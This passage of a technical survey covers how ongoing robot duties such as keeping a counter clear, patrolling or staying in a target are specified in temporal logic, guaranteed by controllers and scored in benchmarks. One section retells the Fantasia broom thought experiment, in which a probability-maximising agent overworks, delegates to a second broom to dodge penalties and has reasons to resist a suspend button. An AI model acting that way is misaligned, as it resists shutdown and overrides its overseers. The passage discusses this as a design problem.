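Giving the sequence an end makes these formulas decidable, but also turns them into something close to achievement goals with a deadline. De Giacomo and Vardi note that a conditional version, G(d → F c), keeps an interesting meaning on finite sequences. It means "whenever someone puts something down, the counter is clear then or later". But the robot can still satisfy this formula by letting everything pile up and clearing it all at 18:59.

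### A deadline for each cup

What the household probably wants is a limit on each delay. With d for "someone puts something down at this minute", a ten-minute limit is

G(d → F[0,10] c).

This formula sets the limit for the whole counter, not for each object.

The time limit lets an observer establish that the robot has failed. Without it, a cup that has stood there for three hours doesn't prove failure, because the robot may still remove it. Once the limit is added, ten minutes of clutter after an arrival are a violation that later tidying can't repair. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a response that must come eventually is a classic liveness property, but a response that must come within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. This depends on time continuing to pass, because the violation would never occur if the clock could stop at nine minutes.

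A deadline alone still doesn't give the duty an end, since the next cup might stay too long. To make success confirmable as well, the instruction needs both a deadline for each arrival and a last arrival that counts. These are the repaired versions on the same timeline, where the cup arrives at 18:20 and the counter is clear again at 18:26:

| Instruction | Formula | Verdict at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
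| Keep it clear for 15 minutes | G[0,15] c | True since 18:15 |
| Keep it clear for an hour | G[0,60] c | False since 18:20 |
| Shift ends at 19:00; clear again and again | GF c on a finite sequence | True |
| Clear it within 5 minutes of each arrival, with no end | G(d → F[0,5] c) | False since 18:25 |
| Clear it within 10 minutes of each arrival, with no end | G(d → F[0,10] c) | Inconclusive |
| The same, for arrivals up to 19:00 | G[0,60](d → F[0,10] c) | True |

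The last row needs care when a glass arrives late in the shift. If someone put down a glass at 18:55 and it was still there at 19:00, the verdict would remain open until the robot cleared the counter or 19:05 came. In finite-trace logic, if the shift ends at 19:00, the trace ends then too, and the robot would fail even though the glass had stood there for only five minutes. Somebody has to decide whether the robot keeps working past 19:00 or the last few arrivals belong to the next shift.

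For duties with no deadline and no end, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) makes the monitor's report more informative by splitting the inconclusive verdict into *presumably true* and *presumably false*. Its example is "every request is finally acknowledged", on which the three-valued monitor always remains inconclusive. For "whenever someone puts something down, the counter is eventually clear", the report would be presumably true until 18:19, presumably false from 18:20 to 18:25 and presumably true again from 18:26.

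This is useful for an owner who wants to know how things stand, and it matches the way an agent's maintenance goal moves between monitoring and recovery. But it doesn't signal that the task is finished, so a robot that returns to its dock whenever the report is "presumably true" will leave after every cup.

### Patrols and required durations

Patrolling is one of the commonest ongoing duties for mobile robots, and its usual formula belongs to the kind that no observation can settle. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission descriptions from robotics papers and turned the recurring problems into a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a formula. For three rooms, with lᵢ for "the robot is in room i", two of the patterns are:

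Visit: F l₁ ∧ F l₂ ∧ F l₃

Patrolling: GF l₁ ∧ GF l₂ ∧ GF l₃

The robot completes the first mission once it has visited every room, but it never completes the second. Menghi and colleagues give an example of a violation in which the robot visits all three rooms and then only moves between rooms 1 and 3. Watching it do this a thousand times wouldn't prove the violation, because it could still return to room 2 later. A robot that visited each room once a year would satisfy the second mission's formula.

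A planning program can still use the formula. It can produce a route such as "room 1, room 2, room 3, repeat", which satisfies the formula as long as the robot keeps following the route. But a shop owner who wants to check on the robot at night also needs a time limit. GF[0,30] l₂ requires the robot to reach room 2 within 30 minutes after any moment, so half an hour without a visit is enough to show that the robot has violated it.

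Menghi and colleagues also list reaction patterns, which may be closer to how practitioners describe continuing behaviour. In a first automatic comparison with 1,216 formulas from Spectra, a tool for programming robots, 318 matched the reaction pattern "whenever p₁ holds, p₂ holds at the same instant", another 52 matched the visit pattern, and none matched patrolling.

Some languages make it easy to require that a state last for a certain time. One is time window temporal logic, designed for tasks with deadlines (Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, 2016, *Time Window Temporal Logic*). It has a "hold" operator and a "within" operator, so the formula [H⁴A]^[0,10] means "stay at A for 4 time steps within the window from 0 to 10". Every formula has a finite time bound that follows from its windows, so a monitor never has to wait indefinitely.

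Suppose the instruction is to have the counter clear for 40 minutes in a row between 18:00 and 19:00, or [H⁴⁰c]^[0,60]. The cup at 18:20 interrupts the first attempt, and the second can't start until 18:26, too late to finish by 19:00. Vasile and colleagues measure how far the deadlines would have to move for the robot to succeed. Here a six-minute extension is enough, provided that the counter stays clear until 19:06. No extension would satisfy a fixed-window condition that the counter be clear throughout 18:00 to 19:00.

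Mayer, Külz and Althoff (2022), in *CoBRA*, a set of test problems for industrial robots, use both kinds of requirement. A goal with duration t_S counts as fulfilled at time t_f if its final condition is true at t_f and its constraints have held at every moment from t_f − t_S to t_f. For instance, an arm may have to stay out of a milling machine's workspace for a set time while the machine processes a part. If it goes back in too early, it can leave and try again. Other constraints, such as avoiding collisions, apply to the whole task, and one violation is final. Mayer and colleagues deliberately left out unexpected changes in the surroundings, so their durations test whether the robot itself stays still or keeps away. (Hold conditions in other robot benchmarks serve a similar purpose.)

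### Getting from a sentence to a formula

Few people will ever write temporal logic formulas for a kitchen robot. A language model can translate their sentences into formulas, but a small mistake may turn an achievement goal into a maintenance goal. F c (c holds at some point) and G c (c always holds) differ by one letter, and both are well-formed, so no grammar check will catch the error.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, make the same general point about their own translator, which always produces a well-formed formula but not always the intended one. It is a small classifier that can run on the robot. It builds a formula by repeatedly choosing the next symbol, and on a benchmark of instructions for a mine rover it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model. In one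 of their examples, a robot that is at street 5 must from then on avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4, and this applies every time. The translation puts an "until" inside an "always":

G(street 5 → (¬parking lot 2 U house 4)).

The formula uses the strong "until", so whenever the robot has been at street 5, it must also eventually reach house 4. A speaker who only meant to keep the robot out of the parking lot might not expect that requirement.

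General-purpose models make many mistakes on complicated formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random, added rewritten versions and paired each formula with four English descriptions. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a logically equivalent formula for 67.7% of the descriptions, or 69.0% when the prompt included examples. Success fell as the formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested. Some failures were due to faulty descriptions, so average success rose by about ten percentage points after people reviewed the descriptions that every model had failed on and corrected the bad ones.

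These random formulas contain up to nine levels of nested temporal operators, while "whenever someone puts something down, the counter is eventually clear" has two, so the 67.7% is not an estimate for household instructions. It also marks each whole formula as right or wrong, so writing "eventually" instead of "always" counts the same as misplacing a bracket.

The evidence on individual words is mixed, and it doesn't establish an error rate for "until", let alone for "keep". In an example in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o omitted the "until" from an aerospace requirement, along with the conditions for ending a calculation. But in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), newer models generally did better on requirements with a clear "until" or a clear condition and response. Reversing an "if-then" was a more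 persistent mistake there, made by several models. In a kitchen, "if someone puts down a cup, the robot removes it" would become "if the robot removes a cup, someone put it down", which a robot can satisfy by doing nothing.

Human experts don't always agree on how to interpret a requirement either. In a study by Menghi and colleagues, two of the researchers independently matched 436 written requirements with patterns from their catalogue. They could not express 66 of the requirements, and at least one of the two found another 102 ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose different patterns for 156 of them. Some of these differences may be harmless, because different combinations of patterns can be equivalent, but a reader's confidence is evidently not enough to establish what a requirement means.

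Bayat and colleagues ask the user to confirm a plain-English version of the formula before the robot starts. This should catch an "eventually" written in place of an "always". It would help less with c U g, which their system would render as "c holds until g holds". A host could approve that without noticing that the formula now requires the guests to leave. Their system also has to distinguish requirements that can finish from those that can't. Once the robot has satisfied a requirement with a finite completion time, the system can move straight to a new one. An open-ended requirement is never completed, so the user has to interrupt it.

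### A finite task that never ends

A perfect observer can confirm F c at the first minute the counter is clear. A real robot has only a probability that the counter is clear, and this uncertainty alone can make a finite task endless.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known example in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps going until it floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey has programmed the broom to maximise its expected score, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. One problem is that the score omits everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The other is that the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Even if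 this probability is 99.9%, the broom will use any spare resources to raise it slightly.

The same arithmetic applies to the counter. Suppose the robot has cleared it but there is a 1% chance that it missed something, and that each further check would find and remove a missed object nine times out of ten. The probability of success rises from 99% to 99.9%, then to 99.99%, and so on, so there is always another check worth making. An agent that follows the belief-based rules for achievement goals doesn't have this problem, because it drops the goal once it believes the counter is clear, even if another check would make it more certain.

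The broom's reason to keep working also depends on when the cauldron must be full to earn the point. If it must be full at the end of the evening, guarding it is part of the job, and Mickey has in effect assigned a maintenance goal. If it only has to be full at some moment, the broom's only reason to continue after filling it is uncertainty about whether it has succeeded.

An obvious remedy is to penalize effort. If each check of the counter subtracts 0.001 points, the first check is still worth making because it adds 0.009, while the second adds only 0.0009 and so isn't worth making. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent could do. If it applies only to the broom's own movements, the broom could enchant a second broom to do the checking.

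An even simpler option is a threshold, which accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The broom then has no reason to do more, but it still could, because flooding the workshop also meets the threshold. With a time limit, such as "full at some moment before 18:10", nothing the broom does after 18:10 can affect its score, though it may still go to extremes before then.

Other proposals restrict the kind of plan. One penalises side effects, measured against what would have happened if the broom had done nothing. But the penalty may count Mickey's use of the water as a side effect, which would give the broom a reason to stop him. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers*, agents that pick at random from, say, the best 1% of a stock of ordinary plans instead of searching for the very best one. If a disastrous plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn from the full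 stock, its chance rises to at most one in ten thousand. That risk is reassuringly low for a single task, but it accumulates for a robot that makes such choices all day, and somebody still has to supply a stock in which disasters are rare.

Soares also considers a suspend button. If the broom scores less for being suspended than for filling the cauldron, it has a reason to keep Mickey away from the button. If it scores more for being suspended, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Making the two scores exactly equal is difficult because the broom's chance of filling the cauldron changes as it works.

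The broom is a thought experiment about an agent that maximises a probability. A learned policy makes a similar error if it keeps clearing the counter because it has no record of having finished, but a timer would stop it. A programmer can avoid the broom's problem in a kitchen robot by having it stop once it is confident enough that the task is done, rather than giving it a score to maximise. The robot will then sometimes stop with a cup still behind the kettle.

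## When a robot can promise to keep a condition

A formula can state a robot's duty exactly and still be impossible for any robot to guarantee. G c (the counter is always clear) becomes false as soon as a guest puts down a cup, and the robot cannot stop the guest. GF c (the counter becomes clear again and again) is weaker, but it is also false if guests keep putting things down faster than the robot can remove them.

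Control theory calls the second demand stability. A system is *stable* with respect to a set of good states if every possible course of events keeps returning to that set forever. It is *stabilizable* if an agent can act in a way that makes it stable. Nakamura and colleagues argued in 2000 that this is too much to ask of many software agents and robots. Their main example is a database with automatic repair rules. If someone deletes a manager's record, a rule also deletes the manager's department and the records of its staff, so that no record refers to something that no longer exists. Users who submit changes without pause can keep the database inconsistent forever, but that doesn't make the rules faulty.

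In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (2008), Baral, Eiter and colleagues added the example of a cleaner who cannot get a room clean because people keep using it. They traced the difficulty to GF c describing a sequence of states without recording who caused each change. The formula is therefore false both for a robot that never tries to clean and for one that tries but cannot keep up with the people using the room.

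### A window of quiet steps

Their alternative is *k-maintainability*. Roughly, a robot can maintain a condition if it can always restore it within k steps, provided that nobody interferes during those steps. The exact definition describes a world with a finite number of states, in which one thing happens at each step, either an action by the robot or an exogenous event. The two need not take turns, so three guests may each put something down before the robot moves. The definition uses these parts:

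- S is the set of states in which the robot may start, and E is the set of desired states.
- exo(s) lists the exogenous events that can happen in state s.
- K is a *control function*, which assigns to each state one robot action or none.
- Closure(S) contains every state that the world can get into from S through any mixture of exogenous events and the actions that K chooses.
- Unfold_k(s) contains the sequences of states that can follow from s if only the robot acts, for k steps or until K has no further action.

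The control function K *k-maintains* S with respect to E if

{s₀, …, s_l} ∩ E ≠ ∅ for every s in Closure(S) and every sequence s₀, …, s_l in Unfold_k(s).

S is *k-maintainable* if some control function does this. If a guest interrupts the robot partway through, the count restarts from the new state, which is also in the closure. Temporal logic can express the same promise if a label i marks the states where someone has just interfered. The formula is G F[0,k](i ∨ c), which means that at every moment, someone interferes or the counter becomes clear within the next k steps.

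### A counter with room for two items

Suppose at most two items fit on the counter and the robot needs two steps to remove one. In the first step it grips the item, which is still on the counter, and in the second it carries the item away. Guests may put something down whenever there is room. Under its control function, the robot grips an item if its gripper is empty and otherwise carries away the item in the gripper.

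In the worst case, there are two items on the counter and the gripper is empty. The robot then needs four steps to clear the counter, so k is 4. After three steps, the last item would be in the gripper but still on the counter. The table compares four steps with no new items to an evening when a guest puts down a new item after every two steps the robot takes.

| Robot's step | Items left if nobody interferes | Items left with a new item after every second step |
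|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1: grip | 2 | 2 |
| 2: carry away | 1 | 1, then 2 |
| 3: grip | 1 | 2 |
| 4: carry away | 0 | 1, then 2 |

The last column can continue like this all night. The robot removes an item every two steps, as fast as it can work, but the counter is never clear. The robot still keeps its promise, because there are never four quiet steps in a row.

The number 4 covers the worst case, and a shorter wait can also be enough. If the guest waits for three steps between items, the counter is clear after the sixth step, just before the next item arrives. Nakamura and colleagues use a more general notion for such cases. They call a set of states *(k, l)-supportable* if the robot reaches a desired state within k steps even when up to l of those steps are exogenous events. The counter is (4, 0)-supportable, which is the same as being 4-maintainable. It is also (7, 1)-supportable,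 since one extra item takes one step to arrive and two to remove.

The robot needs no quiet steps to meet a slightly weaker condition, "at most one item on the counter". Nobody can add to a full counter, so the robot can always finish removing an item from it. The weaker condition is therefore stabilizable, and an owner who wants an unconditional promise could settle for it.

With other changes to the example, no k works. If a guest might put down a casserole that is too heavy for the robot, the closure includes the state with the casserole, and the robot can't clear the counter from there in any number of quiet steps. This is true even if no guest ever brings a casserole. The owner would have to narrow the duty to things the robot can lift. An unreliable gripper has the same effect. If any attempt to grip a cup may fail, one possible sequence contains only failures, and the definition requires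 every sequence to succeed.

A condition can also be stabilizable without being maintainable. If the casserole's owner always comes back for it, the counter keeps becoming clear, but never because of the robot. Nakamura and colleagues had stated that every stabilizable set is maintainable, but Baral and colleagues pointed out this exception in the later paper.

### Finding the control function

A person can find the control function for this counter by hand, but a kitchen with several surfaces and a dishwasher that fills up is harder. Baral and colleagues translate the problem into *Horn clauses*, rules of the form "if these statements are true, then so is that one". A program can draw every conclusion from such rules in time proportional to their total length, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time method for logical clauses in general.

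The statements here have the form "state s is not within i steps of a desired state". In simplified form, the rules are:

1. A state outside E is not within 0 steps.
2. If every action the robot could take in s may lead to a state that is not within i − 1 steps, then s is not within i steps.
3. If an exogenous event can lead from s to a state that is not within k steps, then s counts as not within k steps either.
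4. If a starting state turns out not to be within k steps, no suitable control function exists.

With k = 3, the rules exclude the state with two items on the counter and an empty gripper, because it is more than three steps from a desired state. A guest can produce that state by adding a second item to the counter, so the third rule also excludes the state with one item. A guest can put that one item on a clear counter, so the third rule excludes the clear counter too, and a robot that starts there cannot promise k = 3. With k = 4, the rules exclude no states. The program then builds the control function by choosing, in each state, an action that brings the robot closer to a desired state.

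This takes time proportional to k times the size of the problem's description. If any finite k is acceptable, a second algorithm takes time proportional to the size alone.

Baral and colleagues tested their programs on a system with two storage areas. Objects arrive in the first, and the robot moves them to the second and processes them there. The goal is to have both areas empty. When each area could hold ten objects and started with one, the smallest possible k was 21. Emptying two full areas would take 30 steps, but a robot that always clears the second area before moving another object never lets both fill up. The smallest possible k therefore depends on which states the robot's behaviour allows.

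With room for 20 objects in each area, there are 441 states. For k = 45, the fastest Horn-clause method took 12 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, and a general-purpose logic solver took 854 seconds.

A kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, so a program that has to list them all is impractical. Baral and colleagues proved that when the input describes states by variables, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Exogenous events cause much of this difficulty. The problem is much easier if there are none and k is small and fixed, but a single kind of exogenous event makes it just as hard as the general case, even when k is 1 and every action has only one possible result.

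### Robot failure or an impossible duty

Suppose the owner comes home to a cluttered counter and a log of the evening in one-minute steps. If the log contains four consecutive minutes in which nobody put anything down, and the counter was never clear during them, something is wrong with the robot or the model. The robot may have ignored its control function, or removing a glass may take longer than two minutes.

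If the log contains no such stretch, the owner can't tell from the clutter whether the robot did its job, because a robot that stood idle all evening would also have left a cluttered counter. The owner has to compare the robot's individual actions with the control function to tell an idle robot from the busy one, which carried something away every two minutes.

An owner can also check beforehand whether a duty is realistic. Nakamura and colleagues suggest limiting exogenous events to one in every k · t units of time, where t is the longest that a step can take. For the counter, this means at most one item every four minutes. The spacing matters as well as the average, because sixty items in four hours average one every four minutes, but if they arrive every two minutes for the first two hours, the counter may be cluttered throughout those two hours.

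The calculation also gives the step length the robot needs for a given rate of interference. If guests bring something every three minutes, the robot has to shorten its steps to 45 seconds. Another option is to delay the interference, as database systems do when they block new changes until the repair rules have finished. In a kitchen, the host could put out a tray for used glasses and let the robot empty it when it has time.

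The robot can therefore promise to deal with each arrival within ten minutes only if somebody limits the arrivals. If nobody does, its promise has to mention the quiet steps.

### Why arriving is not enough

So far the robot has only needed to be in the right state. But a moving robot also has a speed, so it may reach the right place and be unable to stay there. Control theorists distinguish two problems. Let x(t) be the robot's state at time t, T the set of target states, and C the set of permitted states, such as those without a collision.

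*Reach-avoid*: there is a time τ such that x(τ) is in T, and x(t) is in C at every t up to τ.

*Reach-avoid-stay* means that x(t) is in C at every t and that, from some time τ onwards, x(t) is also in T.

In both problems, the robot has to succeed against every disturbance within stated limits, such as any wind up to a certain strength. In temporal logic, the second problem is written G C ∧ FG T, which means that C always holds and that, from some point on, T always holds too.

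*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cart on a track. The cart's motor can accelerate it by up to 3 units in either direction, and a disturbance pushes it with up to 2, so against the worst push the cart can rely on braking at 1 unit. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, if we ignore the short time steps of the simulation. The target is a stretch of track 2 units long. A cart that enters it at speed 1.5 and a cart that enters it at speed 3 have both solved the reach-avoid problem. If they brake immediately, the first stops after 1.125 units, inside the target, but the second would need 4.5 units, so it leaves at the other end.

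A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states that a controller can keep the system inside indefinitely. The set is *robust* if the controller can do this despite any permitted disturbance. For the cart, the largest robust set inside the target contains every combination of position and speed from which it can still stop before leaving the target. Just inside the near edge, the cart can be moving at a speed of almost 2, but close to the far edge it has to be nearly at rest. To reach the target and stay there, the cart has to enter this smaller set.

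A reach-avoid objective does not reward a controller for keeping the robot in the target, because nothing after the first arrival counts. A controller that minimizes arrival time will therefore reach the target at high speed. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026) point out in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* that the robot may afterwards leave both the target and the permitted region.

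### Computing where a robot can arrive and stay

Their method calculates a number for every state, and the sign of this number shows whether the robot can succeed from there. Let ℓ(x) be negative inside the target and c(x) negative inside the permitted region. For a run that starts at x and reaches state x(t) at time t, the score is

max{ e^(−γt) ℓ(x(t)), max over s ≤ t of e^(−γs) c(x(s)) }.

The score is negative only if the robot is in the target at time t and has stayed in the permitted region until then. The value V(x) is the score when the robot chooses its movements and the time t to make the score as low as possible, while the disturbance raises it as much as possible. The robot can solve the reach-avoid problem from exactly those states x where V(x) is negative.

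The discount factor e^(−γt), with γ > 0, is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the quantity it multiplies. It ensures that a program can start from any guess for V, improve it repeatedly, and converge on the right answer.

To make the robot stay in the target, Li and colleagues first compute a robust controlled invariant set inside it, with a controller that keeps the robot in that set and steers it towards the smallest such set around a chosen point. They then solve the reach-avoid problem again with the invariant set as the new target. The robot uses the arrival controller until it enters the invariant set, even if it has already entered the original target. It then switches to the controller that keeps it in the set, which runs indefinitely.

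The test used a simulated car that always drives at 1 unit per second and can only steer. Disturbances push it by up to 0.2 units per second in each of two directions, and the target is a disc with a radius of 1. The car cannot stop, so it can stay in the disc only by driving in circles. The reach-avoid car got to the disc and then repeatedly left and returned, which fits the temporal logic formula GF T. The other car entered the disc and settled into a loop inside it, which fits FG T.

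In theory, any positive discount γ gives the same set of states, and a larger one makes the program faster. On a grid of about 156,000 points, the reach-avoid calculation took 76 seconds with γ = 1.5 and under 2 seconds with γ = 10,000. But a large γ shrinks the numbers so quickly that the program can stop before it has found the answer. With γ = 5 and γ = 10, the simulated cars ran out of instructions before they reached the target, because the program had not stored enough intermediate results to steer by. Li and colleagues recommend keeping γ between one and three times a constant that measures how sensitive the robot's motion is to its current state, which for this car means between 1 and 3.

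### A learned version

The car has three state variables, but a grid is impractical for more complicated robots, since even ten points along each of 18 dimensions would make 10¹⁸ points. Chenevert and colleagues follow the same two steps with neural networks instead of a grid. One network learns where the robot can stay, and another learns how to get there. Each trains against an opponent that chooses the disturbances.

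They tried this on two simulated machines. An air taxi with 18 state variables, including the positions and speeds of two other aircraft, had to reach a drop-off point in the wind. A tractor had to pull up beside a moving combine harvester and stay there while the harvester sped up and slowed down. From 1,000 starting states each, a policy trained only for reach-avoid and the new policy gave these results:

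| Policy and test | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid policy reaches it and stays | 0% | 73.5% |
| Reach-avoid-stay policy reaches it and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |

In one run, the reach-avoid tractor began to brake only when it was in the middle of the target. On the same path, the other policy would have braked before the tractor entered the target.

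The comparison shows that a policy can be almost perfect at reaching a goal and still be useless at staying there. It does not measure how often reach-avoid policies fail in general. Chenevert and colleagues deliberately chose machines for which arriving and staying differ a lot, and they took the starting states from the set where their own method predicted success. The reach-avoid policy had also never been trained to stay.

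Without training errors, the method finds exactly the states from which the task is possible. Training errors remove that guarantee, and in the experiment the air taxi failed from 7% of the states that the neural network had marked as safe. The cart is simple enough to analyze without neural networks. Its computed set of workable starting states was about 14 times as large as the one from an older method, so a robot using the older method would have turned down many tasks it could do.

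### Staying until a set time

Many duties end, and a robot may not need an invariant set for these. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) considers only tasks with a fixed final time. It combines five standard problems, including reach-avoid and staying within limits until the final time, into one *generalized reach-avoid* task. The robot succeeds if it reaches a target by the final time or is in a chosen set at the final time, and in either case it must stay within limits until then.

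The final set can be chosen to contain the states from which a robot can carry out a later task. Suppose a robot has to be in its parking bay from 18:00 to 22:00. A program can first compute the states at 18:00 from which the robot can stay in the bay until 22:00, and then compute the earlier states from which it can reach one of those by 18:00. Because the condition covers a fixed window, a robot that could not stay until midnight may still be able to meet it.

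A controller can also sometimes guarantee that at least one of two conditions will be met when it can guarantee neither one alone. In one example, a point starts at −2 on a line and has four seconds. The controller can push it to the right at up to 1 unit per second, and a disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The task is to pass through the zone between −1 and 1 or to finish below 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the zone by always pushing left, or make it finish above 1 by always pushing right. It cannot do both, because the point has to cross the zone to get past 1. The controller can therefore guarantee the task, which testing each condition separately would not reveal.

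### Assumptions behind the guarantees

| Approach | Model | Interference | End of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baral and colleagues | Every state and every possible result of each action | Any number of the listed events, but the robot needs k quiet steps | None |
| Li and colleagues | Equations of motion | Anything within fixed limits | None |
| Chenevert and colleagues | Equations of motion, and training without error | Anything within fixed limits | None in theory; the tests lasted 500 time steps |
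| Hirsch and colleagues | Equations of motion, which may change at known times | Anything within fixed limits | The final time |

Unlike the other three, the first approach allows lapses, however many events cause them, and promises recovery once the events pause. An invariant set allows no lapses once the system enters it, but every disturbance must be weak enough for the robot to resist. A guest who puts down a cup takes the counter from clear to cluttered in one step, and the robot can't resist that. So as long as guests can reach the counter, no set of clear-counter states is invariant, and no robot can promise the strict reading of "keep the counter clear".

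Small errors in the equations of motion are less of a problem, because an engineer can count them as part of the disturbance. Allowing for a larger disturbance leaves fewer states from which the robot can promise to keep the condition. If the cart has to allow for pushes of 2.5 instead of 2, it has only half as much braking to rely on, and the highest speed at which it can enter the target and stay there drops from 2 to about 1.4. If the pushes can be stronger than its motor, it cannot promise to stay at all.

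All four approaches assume that the robot knows its current state, since the controller uses that state to choose each action. If the robot overlooks a cup, the cup can still be there after four quiet minutes, and the log would show a broken promise even though the control function is correct.

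## How robot benchmarks record completion

Robot benchmark designers must decide which moments of a trial count towards the score. The air taxi that Chenevert and colleagues trained only to arrive would score almost perfectly if the trial ended on arrival, but zero if it also had to stay there.

Every benchmark here has a *success predicate*, a test that is true or false of a single state, such as "the drawer is open by at least 10 cm". A *scoring rule* turns the results of that test into one verdict on a whole trial. To compare the rules, suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer in a trial of 300 steps, at 20 steps per second. The drawer is open from step 40 to step 60 and again from step 200 to step 280, and it is shut at all other steps, including the last.

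### Success at any moment

Under *any-time success*, a trial counts as a success if the condition is true at any step. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for robot arms that learn tasks from scratch, with a video model's estimates of progress as their only reward. Each trained policy runs for a fixed number of steps, and briefly lifting an object is enough to succeed. The drawer trial succeeds at step 40, and nothing that happens later changes the result.

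Their descriptions of individual tasks are less uniform. In four of the five real-robot tasks they describe in detail, the robot may succeed "at any point in the episode". In the fifth, a can has to "end up" within 1 cm of a cube, which sounds more like a condition on the last state. A can that came within 1 cm of the cube and then slid past it would meet the first kind of condition but not the second.

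During training, the reward at each step is proportional to the estimated progress, within limits. A policy that opens the drawer and leaves it open should therefore collect more reward than one that opens it and lets it shut, even though both get the same score.

Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, also counts success at any moment. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, write the rule as

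‖o − g‖₂ < ε at least once during the episode,

where o is the object's position, g the goal position and ε the permitted distance. They note that this is less restrictive than counting only success at the end. One of the tasks is to push a football into a goal. By the distance test, a ball that rolls through the goal position at full speed does as well as one that comes to rest there.

### Ending the trial at the first success

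Some benchmarks stop the trial as soon as the predicate is true. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) let six general-purpose AI models control a simulated arm on LIBERO-10, a set of ten manipulation tasks. Each time a model chooses a target position, the software divides the movement into an average of about eleven small actions and runs the success checker after every one. If the task is complete, the trial ends as a success, even if the arm has not finished the movement.

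Ending a trial at the first success gives the same verdict as any-time success but leaves a shorter record. The drawer trial would end at step 40, so the record would not show that the drawer was shut again at step 61.

Early stopping also limits how well a benchmark can measure whether a robot recognises that it has finished. The models could call a function named `done`, but a trial ended as soon as the task was complete, so every call to `done` was a mistake. Of the 1,400 failed trials, 287 ended with such a call. The 400 successful trials ended before a model could call `done` correctly, so a model that would have recognised the finished task got the same score as one that would have carried on.

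Ending a trial early can also weaken a test that requires the goal to be true at the end. *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes APPL, a system in which a language model completes long tasks by calling learned skills one after another. The formal objective requires the goal to be true at the last observation. But the executor, the program that runs the skills, interrupts a skill as soon as the overall goal is true, and the experiments on long tasks credit success at that moment, so they test only whether the robot reaches the goal once.

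To require the drawer to stay open for 300 steps, the designers would have to change the executor as well as the scoring rule, because the skill would otherwise stop on the first of those steps.

The executor's interruption matters most when stopping is part of the task. In half of APPL's 40 "task-level" cases, the robot had to complete only the first part of a sequence shown in demonstrations. APPL succeeded in 92.5% of all 40, but the executor intervened when the goal became true, so the result doesn't show whether the language model would have stopped there unaided.

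Before deployment, APPL tests its skills by a different rule. It runs each one for 1.5 times as long as the demonstration and checks only the final state. A skill that opens a drawer and then lets it shut fails this test, although it might work if the executor stopped it in time.

On a task with a covered peg, the test report steered the language model away from a useful skill. The system succeeded 1 time out of 8, compared with 8 out of 8 for a version without these tests. Jiang and colleagues link this to both the fixed running time and the starting states taken from the demonstrations. The mismatch in scoring rules may therefore explain only part of the drop.

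### Final states and short holds

*Final success* depends only on the last state, so the drawer trial fails. It would have passed if the designers had set the limit at 280 steps instead of 300. Under the 300-step limit, an arm that first opened the drawer at step 300 would pass, even though the trial would end before showing whether the drawer stayed open.

A hold condition requires success for a set number of consecutive steps. With a ten-step hold, the drawer trial passes at step 49. With a 60-step hold, the first opening is too short, and the trial passes during the second, at step 259. The second opening lasts 81 steps, so the trial would fail with a hold longer than that.

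*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests real robots that have to recover from failed attempts. A person watches the video and counts a success only if the robot reaches the goal within five minutes and the result looks stable for at least three seconds after the last corrective action. If a stacked cube falls after two seconds, the robot may stack it again. But some mistakes are final, such as displacing the lower cube. In a sweeping task, the robot may empty its dustpan only once.

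In the drawer trial, three seconds is 60 steps, so the trial passes if the arm made its last correction by step 220. The rule doesn't cover what happens to the drawer after step 280.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Playground*, combine a hold with a test of the final state. Their 410 simulated task environments include puzzles, household jobs and launching projectiles at targets. The required period of stability depends on the task:

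| Task | Required stability | Maximum simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a Rubik's cube | 0.5 s | 3,660 s |
| Arranging a bookshelf | 0.5 s | 50 to 410 s |
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 s | 600 s |
| Household sequences | 1 s | 300 s |
| Taking apart an interlocking puzzle | 1 s | 1,200 s |
| Assembling an interlocking puzzle | 2 s | 1,200 s |

These periods are long enough to show that a ring is properly on its peg or that a piece has stopped moving, but too short to show that a robot can maintain a condition over time. The drawer trial would meet any of the required periods, but it fails here because of its final state.

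Some of the launching tasks are closer to maintenance goals. The robot has to hit certain targets without damaging protected objects, and monitoring continues for at least three seconds after the last required hit, presumably because something may still be falling. Damage to a protected object during that time is a violation that the robot cannot undo. This is a fixed-window condition, although the robot can do little but wait until the window ends.

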